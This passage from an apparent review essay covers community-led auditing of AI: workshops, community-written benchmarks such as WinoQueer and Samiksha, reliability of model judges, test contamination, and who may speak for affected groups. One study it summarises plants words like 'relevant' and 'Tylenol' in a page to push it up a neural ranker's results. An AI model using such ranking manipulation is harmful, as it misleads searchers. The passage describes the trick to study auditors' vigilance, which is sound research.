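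The group that examined the labelling project observed that queer workers in countries that criminalise homosexuality can't explain to anyone why the material distresses them without endangering themselves. The moderation group asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and argued that a biased definition would lead the program to remove drag performers' pictures even if the program worked well. The therapy group worried that transcripts from a profession that long treated homosexuality as an illness would teach the chatbot the same attitudes, but acknowledged that a flawed chatbot might be better than nothing for a teenager with no safe way to see a therapist.

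All four groups traced harms to the choice of problem and the collection of data, both of which come before model training. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise traced the problem with the health-care algorithm to the decision to predict costs. However, the worksheet led participants through each stage of development, with prompts such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?" Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that this shared structure may explain why the groups agreed.

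Pranav and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The participants all came from one conference and had technical backgrounds in AI, so the results don't show what queer people without that training would notice. The systems were hypothetical, so nobody could test whether the therapy chatbot treated queerness as an illness. Because no ordinary audit examined the same four systems, the results also can't show that the participants found anything technical auditors would have missed. The researchers call the workshop a proof of concept.

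The published account also cites earlier studies that support many of the participants' points. These studies make the points more credible, but they also show that researchers already knew about many of the harms. The workshop is best understood as a quick way to list things to test. To turn the list into an audit, somebody would have to test a real product.

### A search engine with a planted fault

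PHAWM, a British project, develops methods and software for people without AI expertise to audit AI systems. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), a study linked to PHAWM, gave participants a working system, which the EurIPS workshop could not do. The researchers ran three workshops in Glasgow with 21 people, mostly students and university staff, and paid each £40. Participants searched a copy of Wikipedia with two ranking programs. The older one, BM25, matches keywords, while MonoT5 uses a neural network to judge what a page is about.

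For the search "famous doctor", the researchers rated the results for relevance and calculated a standard measure of ranking quality:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the result in position $i$, and $Z$ is the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Lower-ranked results count for less. BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1.

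Participants also preferred MonoT5's results, but they noticed that the famous doctors in them were mostly dead, male and European. The formula can't detect this, because $r_i$ records only whether a page is about a famous doctor. An expert could have found the imbalance by counting, and researchers have measures for it. The participants contributed by raising it without being told to measure it, although an introductory exercise had shown them a search for "chemist" with a similar lack of diversity.

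In the last task, the researchers planted a fault. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney, then searched for "Tylenol", a painkiller. The page rose from 17th place into the top five because MonoT5 is vulnerable to this trick. The researchers showed only five results to make the odd one easier to spot.

Participants at first accepted the ranking as genuine. They became suspicious only after the facilitators had repeatedly asked them to look more closely at individual results. One then noticed that the summary named Tylenol twice in the same list of brands. Rezk and colleagues think MonoT5's good performance in the earlier tasks had made people trust it.

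This is a valuable result, because few studies of participatory auditing include a fault that the researchers know exists. It shows that calling an exercise an audit doesn't make people vigilant. But the test was rather hard, because the earlier tasks had built up the participants' trust, and Tylenol is an American brand that shops in Britain don't generally sell, so some of them may not have known what results to expect. They also had no particular stake in painkillers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether members of an affected community would miss a fault that harmed them. No group of experts did the same task, so the experiment can't show that experts would have done better.

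### Teachers in Hawaiʻi

Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of their teachers now prepare lessons with chatbots. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu in March 2025. They wanted to learn what these teachers would look for in an audit and what sort of tool would help them.

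The teachers described five problems with the way AI represented Hawaiian culture:

- It got things wrong. ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui that one teacher's class was studying.
- It was superficial. A maths puzzle for Honolulu pupils was about picking pineapples, a fruit that some teachers associated with plantations and colonisation.
- It told history from a Western point of view. One teacher asked where the perspective of Queen Liliʻuokalani was.
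- It ignored the islands' diversity. Every child in a generated classroom looked Polynesian, though one teacher estimated that about 30% of the pupils at her school were white.
- It treated the culture as belonging to the past. The same classroom looked to some teachers like one from the 1980s.

The researchers chose the puzzle and the pictures, and they opened each workshop with a talk that covered bias in AI, so the teachers knew what kind of problem to look for. Half of the teachers, though, said they had already come across biased outputs in their own work.

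The teachers did not all see the same problems. Some teachers in one workshop saw nothing biased in the pineapple puzzle. When the researchers showed a faulty picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, participants there said they had never heard of the object. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the picture at once and predicted that new arrivals from the mainland would use it without questioning it. All of them taught in Hawaiʻi, but they differed in how well they knew the culture. This supports a specific form of the inversion thesis, and it shows that recruiting "local teachers" does not guarantee that they will catch cultural errors.

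Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary with the person who passes them on, so they can't be checked against a single correct version, as ordinary fact-checking requires. One group of teachers therefore wanted a tool that would show who wrote a source, who taught the writer, and who taught that teacher. The designers of a general-purpose auditing tool would probably leave this out because they wouldn't know that anyone needed it.

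Knowing a source's lineage helps a teacher decide whether to trust the source, but not whether the chatbot has repeated it accurately. ChatGPT could have muddled the two Māui stories even if both had come from respected elders, so a teacher would still have to compare the answer with the originals.

Zhao and colleagues combined the teachers' ideas into a design for a browser extension. Users would flag doubtful answers, and the extension would pass flags from less experienced people to someone with more cultural knowledge. The community would store the reports locally, so that technology companies could not train models on them without permission. The extension is still a design, and linking a chatbot's answer to the texts behind it remains technically difficult, although finding related sources is easier. Teachers complained that checking AI's work already takes up their time, and nobody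 yet knows whether they would use the extension.

### When every user sees a different chatbot

Twitter's users could check one another's results because anyone who posted the same picture got the same crop, but a chatbot that remembers its users gives different people different answers to the same question. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026), Hannah Cha, who also worked on the Hawaiʻi study, argues that most audits miss the resulting harms and criticises three assumptions behind those audits.

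Auditors usually test a chatbot in a session with no memory of earlier conversations, so they can't see what develops over months of use. They compare broad groups, although two people from the same group may read the same reply differently. They also test once, while both the chatbot and its user keep changing. For example, a user might enjoy restaurant tips based on her ethnic background and later find them reductive.

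Cha argues that trying to solve the problem by having a chatbot learn what each person dislikes would put the most work on people whose views are furthest from the chatbot's defaults. They would have to correct it more often and tell it more about themselves, while other users would get acceptable answers without trying. She proposes that users be able to mark a reply as harmful during the conversation and explain why if they wish. To share the work, they could also adopt or reject descriptions of harm that other people have written.

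Cha presents no new data, so the size of the problem is unknown. Her examples suggest that conventional methods can detect some of it. She cites research in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names common among Black people, and *Little Women* to users with women's names. The researchers found this by varying the names, much as earlier researchers did with job applications. Auditors could invent longer user histories and vary them in the same way. They could never test every history, since 20 yes-or-no facts about a user can combine in over a million ways. An invented history may also leave out whatever triggers the harm.

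A chatbot user sees only her own conversations, so she can't tell whether the chatbot treats other people better, just as a woman who is never shown an advert for a highly paid job can't tell that others are. Letting users flag harmful replies reveals only the harms they can recognise. To find other harms, someone has to compare many users' records, as the Shipt workers did.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a tool for collecting such records. Community members contribute their real conversations with chatbots, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked. The community can then look for patterns that matter to it. These records come closer than a fresh session to the conditions Cha is worried about, but people have to share conversations that may cover their health, money or relationships. Those with the most to lose from a leak are probably the least likely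 to volunteer, so a harm that mainly affects them could go unnoticed even in a large collection.

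## Tests and scoring rules written with communities

The teachers in Hawaiʻi judged chatbots as they were in March 2025. To learn whether a newer chatbot still muddles the stories about Māui, somebody would have to reconvene the teachers or turn their complaints into a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Developers can easily run a benchmark on every new model, and they already use benchmarks to compare models, so a community that helps to write one may influence systems that don't exist yet. However, its members no longer judge each answer themselves, and the scoring rule covers only the part of their experience that somebody managed to write down.

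### From an account to a score

Suppose a gay man asks a chatbot how to arrange his spouse's funeral, and the chatbot offers condolences on the death of his wife. Turning his complaint into a benchmark takes four steps, and each can leave out part of what he complained about.

| Step | Result | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "The chatbot assumes that a user is straight" | Why the mistake hurt more in a message about a death |
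| Test items | 100 messages in which a man mentions his spouse | Other forms of the assumption, for instance in advice about dating |
| Scoring rule | A reply fails if it contains the word "wife" | Replies that avoid the word but still assume he married a woman |
| Score | 94% of replies pass | Whether the six failures were all about funerals |

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) borrow a similar sequence from the social sciences in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They point out that separating the definition from the other steps lets people help decide what to measure without knowing how the software will measure it.

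### Turning comments into definitions

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) set out to write chatbot rules based on the views of people whom developers rarely consult. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two each for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. The groups discussed sample conversations with a chatbot, and two of the researchers turned their comments into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", for example, the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different groups and asked outside experts to check the wording against what participants had said, which resulted in 38 rules.

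Merging made the rules shorter and vaguer. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot tells him that he no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant worried that such an answer could discourage someone from applying to university. The merged rule is only that a chatbot should not assume things about users that they have not stated. Bergman and colleagues suggest giving the participants' reasons to the people who apply the rules, which would restore some of the lost detail.

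They also compared the focus groups' rules with those that developers published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2 in 2022 and 2023. They sorted all the rules into categories, sometimes placing one rule in several. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the placements for the focus groups' rules, 4% for Sparrow's and none for the other two models'. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of placements for the focus groups' rules and between 30% and 73% for the developers'.

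The study's design may explain much of the difference. To protect participants, the researchers left out the most toxic conversations and chose ambiguous ones, so the groups had less reason to ask for rules against obvious harm. The study also had no focus groups of white men. People of any background might want a chatbot to be fair and cite its sources, so the comparison shows how developers differ from the public more clearly than it shows how marginalised people differ from everyone else. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether rules like theirs reduce harm.

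Some complaints are hard to put into a rule at all. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, take their title from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink says that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant. The researchers asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to write prompts for pictures of their own cultures, comment on the resulting images and discuss them in four-hour workshops. Participants judged the pictures in five ways:

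- Incorrectness: a real object looks wrong. The image generator could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- Missingness: something expected is absent. One participant never saw a beach, although Sri Lanka is an island.
- Specificity: a detail belongs to another region or group, such as the wrong style of sari.
- Coherence: things appear together that don't belong together, such as people boating at a Sikh temple.
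- Connotation: the picture suggests something that participants reject, for instance that Pakistan is stuck in the past.

Only incorrectness usually has a single right answer. To judge the rest, participants relied on knowledge they sometimes could not explain, and several said only that a picture had "a vibe". They also disagreed. Some wanted pictures of Pakistani cities to include stray cats and electricity poles, while others worried that such details would confirm stereotypes.

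Qadri and colleagues conclude that thin measures can't capture representation by themselves and recommend workshops alongside benchmarks. That seems right, but some thick complaints are easy to turn into counts once somebody has made them. A Pakistani participant objected that every man in the pictures had a beard. No single picture was wrong, so a test that scores images one at a time would miss the problem. Once the workshop had identified it, a test could detect it by counting beards across a hundred images. Deciding how many beards there should be is harder, because the current proportion of bearded men in Pakistan may not be what Pakistanis want the pictures to show.

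### Turning survey answers into test items

*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest well-known benchmark of this kind. The researchers surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults about stereotypes that had harmed them and extracted 182 distinct claims from the answers, such as that queer people are sinful. They inserted these claims into 11 sentence templates with various names and identity words, then paired each sentence with one that made the same claim about straight or cisgender people, which gave 45,540 pairs.

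The score compares how probable a language model finds the two sentences in each pair:

$$B = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s(q_j) > s(c_j)\right]$$

Here $q_j$ is the sentence about queer people, $c_j$ is its counterpart, and $s$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the words the two sentences share. $B$ is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability when it is about queer people. The ideal score is 50. Twenty models averaged 66.5, with scores from 55.8 to 79.8.

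Those models, which include BERT and GPT-2, are now of historical interest, but the scoring rule has weaknesses that don't depend on the model. It counts a tiny difference in probability the same as a huge one, and it doesn't show what a chatbot would write to a user. The overall score can also hide opposite errors. The medium-sized GPT-2 scored 97.3 on sentences about asexual people and 27.2 on those about transgender people, but its overall score was 55.8, which is close to ideal.

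The method has since worked for another community. For *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) surveyed 203 Jewish respondents and built WinoSemitism, a benchmark for antisemitism on which 20 models averaged 69.0. Most respondents were white, American and Ashkenazi. Too few described stereotypes about particular Jewish groups for the researchers to score most of those groups separately.

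Extracting the claims is slow and distressing, since the readers should ideally belong to the community and must spend hours reading accounts of hatred towards people like themselves. The researchers therefore tried using GPT-3.5 instead. Its phrases exactly matched a human reader's in 18% of cases for the Jewish survey and 5% for the LGBTQ+ one. Exact matching rejects even good paraphrases, but the researchers also checked the phrases by hand and judged their quality unacceptable. Today's models would probably do much better. Someone from the community would still have to check their work, though checking a list of phrases takes less time than reading every answer.

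### Health questions in three languages

WinoQueer's items are sentences that no user would type. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, wanted realistic questions for testing health chatbots in India, where many such tests are translated medical exams. Their project, Samiksha, began with interviews at five health organisations, most of which had already run chatbots. The researchers used the interviews to choose eight topics and added a category for everything else. They then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions.

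The questions often combine medicine with family life. One woman had her first child by Caesarean six years ago, and her relatives are urging her to have another. She wants to know whether she can give birth vaginally this time. Another writer has heard that papaya leaves cure dengue. A medical exam question probably wouldn't mention the woman's relatives, but a useful answer to her may need to consider them.

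The examples that researchers gave the writers influenced their questions. After a sample question about snakebite, several people asked about rat bites. The scoring also left out some of the health organisations' advice. They had said that a good chatbot should first ask for missing details, because people tend to leave them out. But the test allowed only one reply per question, and the researchers reduced the advice to four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. A chatbot that asked for missing details, as the organisations advised, could lose marks for an incomplete answer.

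The raters were also not medical experts. They judged whether an answer seemed accurate and found this difficult, so a fluent but wrong answer could score well. Hamna and colleagues accept that accuracy and safety need separate ratings from experts.

Twenty-three native speakers rated the answers of three models, and two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers. The automated and human ratings had a correlation of only about 0.13, so one explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. The two sets of automated ratings correlated more strongly with each other, at about 0.40. Noise in the human ratings and the automated judges' tendency to give nearly every answer top marks may explain some of the gap, since both lower a correlation. But the rankings also differed. In direct comparisons, people ranked Qwen3 first, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. All the judges ranked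 Llama 3.1 last. Automated scores may therefore be good enough to identify a clearly weaker model, but not to choose between two good ones.

### Rubrics for a cane, a drum and a boat

Johnson and colleagues gave their automated judge more specific instructions. They worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In online workshops, participants looked at pictures of objects from their own culture, or heard them described. They said which pictures were fit to show the public and listed what a good picture needs. The researchers turned the answers into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. The rubric for a guide cane has seven criteria, including that the cane has a tip at the bottom and doesn't look like a wooden walking stick.

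For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics without input from participants. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was similar to the community's. But its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user can't see. Its rubric for the Mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black disc that gives the drum its tone.

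Participants also contributed preferences that could not come from factual knowledge alone. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard because it draws attention to reading and writing by touch. Such preferences are the best reason to expect community rubrics to remain useful as models learn more facts. However, the researchers compared the content of the community's rubrics with that of GPT-4o's, which reveals GPT-4o's mistakes but not how much they would change a model's score.

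An image passed only if it met every criterion, so a model that met each of the cane's seven criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 48% of the time. The researchers dropped criteria that participants disputed, such as whether a cane may have red tape on it, and they acknowledge that this can favour the dominant view within a community.

When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority judgement on more than 80% of the pictures. That figure is probably too high, because the rubrics came from judgements of the same pictures. The highest achievable match is also unclear, because participants disagreed with one another on a third of the pictures.

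The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 50 new images of each object and compared its verdicts with a researcher's. The two agreed on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. However, the researcher failed most of the images, so a judge that failed every image would also have agreed with the researcher most of the time. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, account for this.

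| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every image failed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0 |

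For five of the six objects, marking every image as a fail would have matched the researcher's judgements at least as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's judgements were useful for canes and sarees, but close to worthless for the board game and the boat. It handled colour well and shape badly, agreeing with the researcher on 98% of images about whether a cane was white but on only 39% about whether braille dots formed valid characters.

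Nobody compared GPT-4o with the participants directly. If it agrees with the researcher 83% of the time, the researcher agrees with the participants' majority 80% of the time, and the two sets of disagreements are unrelated, it would match the participants on about 70% of images. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may recognize shapes better. Anyone using a model as a judge can check its scores by having community members score a sample of the same images.

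### What the usual benchmarks contain

Community benchmarks are useful where they cover topics that standard ones miss. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and found that 362 (8.4%) were about the Global South. A count by region would not show that 117 of these are about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The researchers traced all 117 to one contributor. Without the questions about Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

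They also sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. English accounted for 76% of the conversations, although they cite an International Telecommunication Union estimate that about 26% of internet users speak English. The sample comes from a dataset released in 2023, so the mix of languages may have changed.

These counts are more convincing than the study's main measure, a score for how far each question excludes other cultures' knowledge. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of 12, and 50 questions the researchers wrote, partly about oral traditions, averaged 0.64. But one of the six dimensions, reliance on English-language archives, added 1 point to every SimpleQA question and nothing to the researchers' own. Without it, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64. On two other dimensions, the two human coders agreed less often than chance would predict,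 even after discussing their differences.

Zahra and colleagues recommend that affected communities help define what counts as a correct answer. They derived their own scoring scheme from academic theory, so their study does not show how communities would define a correct answer.

### Old tests and trained models

A benchmark can become outdated as the community changes. An Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops said that her mother and grandmother used to cover their heads, but that women in Punjabi villages no longer do. A rubric written in her mother's day might have required the head covering, and it would now fail accurate pictures. Felkner and colleagues hoped that WinoQueer would keep up with changes in the language of LGBTQ+ people, but that requires someone to edit its sentences.

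Developers can also train a model to do well on the test without fixing the underlying problem. Felkner and colleagues trained 16 models on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics, which lowered their average WinoQueer score from 66.5 to 49.5, where 50 is ideal. But half of the models then scored below 50, one of them as low as 36.7, while another still scored 70.3. A score below 50 means that a model more often attaches the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people, and the researchers say nobody has worked out what this means in practice. They trained on general tweets, but a developer who trained on the test sentences themselves could probably reach 50 without changing any stereotype outside the benchmark.

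Test questions can end up in training data by accident, because companies train models on huge collections of internet text. Zahra and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that its training data included most of the question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark about reading scientific charts.

Training to a test can help. If a developer trains an image generator until its pictures of guide canes meet all seven criteria, blind people get the better pictures they asked for. Such training causes trouble when the test items are only a sample of a larger problem, as WinoQueer's 182 claims are.

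One remedy is to keep some items secret and compare a model's scores on the public and secret ones. If it scores 95% on the public items and 80% on secret ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the public items. But the secret items must differ substantially from the public ones. Each of WinoQueer's claims appears in about 250 pairs, so researchers would have to hide every pair for some claims, because hiding half of the pairs at random would leave almost every claim public.

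Another remedy is to revise the test regularly. WinoQueer replaced an earlier version, which *Towards WinoQueer* (2022) introduced before the researchers had run their survey. Hamna and colleagues plan to consult health organisations repeatedly as Samiksha grows, and to start paying them. Revision makes scores harder to compare over time, since a model may score lower only because the new items are harder. Running the same few models on both versions would show how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

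Community ownership could help with both problems. A community that owned the items could decide who sees them, retire those that no longer fit, and object when a company advertises a high score on an outdated version. The Hawaiʻi teachers wanted similar control over their reports of chatbot errors. Johnson and colleagues call for projects in which communities own the decisions about measurement, but they describe their own project as consultation.

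When a community owns a test and keeps its items secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. A developer may then dispute a bad score, and the community may need an independent body to inspect the test. The community would also need money and technical help to run the test on each new model, and people willing to keep reading new accounts of harm.

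## Who speaks for an affected community

If a community owns a test of chatbots, a few of its members will write the questions, and outsiders will treat those questions as the whole community's. The same problem arises in research, where readers of a study with 16 interviewees come away thinking they know what queer people or blind people want from AI.

A person can claim to speak for a community on three different grounds. She may resemble its other members, so that her views are a fair guide to theirs. The members may have authorised her to speak or decide for them. Or she may know something from experience that her listeners don't.

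### Resemblance, authority and experience

*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a person could represent a community without belonging to it. Three organisations for people with dwarfism or vision impairments each assembled 400 photographs of community members for training and testing image generators. They had to decide who could use the pictures and for what. Misuse was a real risk, because people had already used AI to create fake influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. At each organisation, one project lead worked out the licence terms and had the final say over the dataset. Only two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented.

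The third lead had the authority to speak for the members but did not resemble them. Suppose a member of the same organisation had once found her photograph on a website that mocked people like her. She would know more than the lead about how misuse affects a person, but she would have no right to set terms for anyone else's photograph. Fifty members picked at random would give a better idea of what the membership wants than either of them, but nobody would have authorised them to sign a licence.

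The right person to speak for a community therefore depends on the task. Someone who has experienced a harm is best placed to explain what it consists of, and someone who resembles most members is best placed to report what they think. Authority matters most when the task is to give away members' rights, and it is often the hardest of the three to obtain. The tribe that asked for a suicide-risk tool could pass a resolution letting researchers analyse its records, but patients whom a hospital's software ranks too low have no council that could give such permission.

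### The case against deference

People who worry about speaking for a group they don't belong to often defer to whichever member is present. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, argues against making this a habit. He starts with a phone call from Helen, a freelance journalist. She offered him a story she had planned to write, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is a professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind.

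Social advantages affect who reaches universities, newsrooms and conferences. Táíwò's parents could move to the United States because immigration law favoured skilled workers after 1965. Their resources helped him into advanced classes at school and then into higher education. These advantages led to his conversation with Helen, but they also made his life unlike the lives she wanted to write about.

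This kind of selection can reverse a result even if every speaker belongs to the group. Suppose that 10% of a community's members have degrees, and that 70% of these graduates support a proposal, compared with 30% of the other members. Overall support is 34%. If a company gives 80% of the seats on its advisory panel to graduates, support on the panel will be about 62%, and adding more seats in the same proportions won't correct this.

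Deferring to the community members who are present can reinforce the process that selected them. They gain attention and influence over the group's agenda, while nobody asks why other members are missing. Táíwò calls it elite capture when a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He adds that people who defer can avoid responsibility for the answer, though he accepts that the person they defer to may know more than anyone else in the room.

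Lastly, Táíwò argues that humiliation and deprivation destroy more often than they educate, writing that "oppression is not a prep school". He still accepts the achievement thesis, which holds that people can build understanding out of hardship by working at it together. He presents his claim about how rarely oppression educates as a conviction and offers no data for it.

The argument about selection doesn't depend on that conviction. It shows that a speaker may be a poor guide to what her group thinks, even if she is right. A Black professor whom the police keep stopping has good evidence about traffic stops, whatever his salary, but he is less likely to know how a welfare program treats claimants.

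### When to take someone's word

Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, agree that standpoint theory doesn't call for deference, which they define as accepting another person's judgement as one's own. They have no objection to practical deference, as when most people defer to climate scientists because they lack the time to do the research themselves. Pure deference is appropriate only for truths that a person could not reach through any amount of work. They hold that outsiders can reach the facts about oppression, because outsiders can achieve a standpoint too.

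Tilton and Toole discuss an example from the philosophers Pearlman and Williams. A non-binary person says that it is harmful to mark gender-neutral toilets with pictures of mermaids or aliens. Pearlman and Williams think a cisgender listener should accept this even if the speaker gives no reasons. Tilton and Toole reply that a listener who defers in this way couldn't explain the problem to anyone else or recognise a similar one later. If deferring becomes a habit, it also leaves all the work of getting things right to people who are already overburdened.

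They would prefer listeners to give the testimony special weight and look for the reasons behind it, especially when it surprises them. The same applies when a marginalised person disputes something progressives consider settled.

How much weight a report deserves remains vague, but a developer could start by comparing the effort of checking it with the effort of acting on it. If a blind tester reports that her screen reader can't read a button, the developer should believe her and fix it. If she says that the company's hiring software marks blind applicants down, the developer has good reason to test the software. If she says that a generated picture humiliated her, there is little left to check, though she can speak only for herself.

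### Answering to people who are absent

Táíwò proposes instead building institutions that answer to people who aren't in the room. His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in April 2014. Within a month, residents were reporting discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty scientists, maintained that the water was safe and left two contaminated samples out of a report. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits and showed that the report was false. The state later agreed to a $600 million settlement. The emergency manager who had overseen the change was African American, like many of the residents, but this had not protected them.

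Flint residents could tell something was wrong with their water, but lead has no colour or smell, so they needed laboratories to identify it. Flint is a weaker example of answering to absent people, because the residents who ran the campaign were present. An institution could do more for absent people by letting them reopen its decisions later and by publishing which groups it failed to reach.

### Disagreement, overlapping identities and danger

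Most AI projects find participants in whatever way is practical. Kim, Balloli and colleagues reviewed 37 projects for *RelAItionship Building* (2025) and found that researchers mostly recruited through organisations, such as advocacy groups. They also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One of the five also approached strangers, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Another regretted leaving out a group, though ethics approval and other obstacles to including it might have added years to the study. Kim and colleagues' own sample had a similar problem, since they chose interviewees from researchers they already knew of.

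Researchers could instead survey a random sample of the community or hold an assembly, in which a few dozen members, ideally drawn by lot, hear evidence and discuss it before voting. Each method has different weaknesses.

| | Random sample | Organised group | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Shows how opinion divides, but gives little room for reasons | Often presents an agreed position and leaves out dissent | Lets members answer one another, and a vote records the minority |
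| Overlapping identities | Includes few people from small subgroups unless researchers recruit extra | May neglect subgroups that have little influence in it | Can reserve seats, but one or two people then stand for a whole subgroup |
| People in danger | Can offer anonymity, though some will still refuse | Can pass on accounts from people who trust it | Usually requires people to appear in front of others |

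A survey can show that a community is split 60 to 40, but it can't determine which side a developer should follow. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) points out that members may disagree about whether an AI output misrepresents them, and that it is unclear who has the authority to decide. The paper uses a test from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that justice requires letting everyone take part in society as equals. A group's demand is justified if current arrangements prevent its members from taking part as equals, and if meeting the demand would not subordinate anyone else inside or outside the group. A religious minority's demand for recognition of practices that undermine women's equal standing would therefore fail, no matter how many members supported it.

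This test rules out some demands, but both sides of a disagreement can pass it. The Pakistani participants disagreed over whether pictures of their cities should include stray cats, and both sides would probably pass. Fraser leaves the decision to public debate, but the least powerful members of the community may be missing from that debate too.

Even a fair sample of 200 people will include only about two members of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the community, such as deaf speakers of a minority language. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) recommends asking at the start who might be left out. For instance, a project on queer speech that recruited through Queer in AI would mostly reach English speakers from the Global North.

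People who can't safely take part, like the hog farms' neighbour who feared for his job, present a harder problem because nobody knows what they would have said. If 30% of a community's members can't safely answer a survey, and 60% of the rest support a proposal, support in the whole community could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, so the survey can't establish that a majority is in favour. Surveying more of the people who feel safe won't narrow this range. Researchers may narrow it by offering anonymity or by working through someone trusted by those who feel unsafe.

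A project can also combine the methods. It could gather accounts through a trusted organisation, survey a sample to find out how many people share the experience, and leave decisions to an assembly or an elected body.

### What participation costs

All these methods take up people's time, and the same people may have to explain the same harm to one research team after another. *Getting Ourselves Together* (Pierre, Crooks and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of demand an epistemic burden and describes three forms of it. Marginalised people spend energy educating others instead of doing their own work. Their listeners may dismiss them as angry or unreasonable. Listeners who do act often receive the credit themselves.

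Pierre and colleagues illustrate this with their own mistakes. In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, four of them began studying official records of police killings in Los Angeles County. They found the records incomplete and inconsistent, and more than 50 people came to an event to help make sense of them. Local groups had already gone door to door collecting accounts of police violence. Two of these groups had no interest in better police data because they wanted to abolish the institutions that produced it. The researchers still concentrated on the official figures, and later gained publications, grants and stronger job applications from the project.

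In 2020, an organiser from a youth group that had taken part said that academics and journalists had used the group's own database of police killings without crediting the group or naming the victims. She said academics were winning grants for this kind of work and wiping away what victims' families had done for years.

Her group had nonetheless successfully lobbied California to open reports on these killings to public requests, so it was not opposed to official records. Researchers may still need to count such deaths, but they can avoid making the same people prove the same harm repeatedly. A community could keep a record that later researchers may consult if they credit it. Pierre and colleagues also suggest that academics include payment for community organisations in their grant proposals and consider naming organisers as co-authors.

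Unpaid work is a common complaint about participatory research. In *Community Harm Risk Assessment Review Board and a Reflective Praxis Guide*, McGee, Garcia and colleagues (2023) asked people at two professional conferences how such research can do harm. Besides poor pay, respondents mentioned questions that bring back traumas, services offered only in exchange for data, and requests that people help with research when their basic needs are unmet. The answers show what practitioners worry about, but not how common each practice is. McGee and colleagues propose a separate review board for harms to communities, because university ethics boards follow a medical model and can miss such harms.

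Testing AI can also expose testers to abuse. To find out whether a chatbot insults disabled people, testers have to try to provoke insults and read the answers, and disabled people may be the best judges of those answers. Having three people rate each answer makes the results more reliable but triples the exposure. Researchers can let testers stop without losing pay, and can reuse the results of earlier audits before asking anyone to collect more abuse.

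### Research that shows only damage

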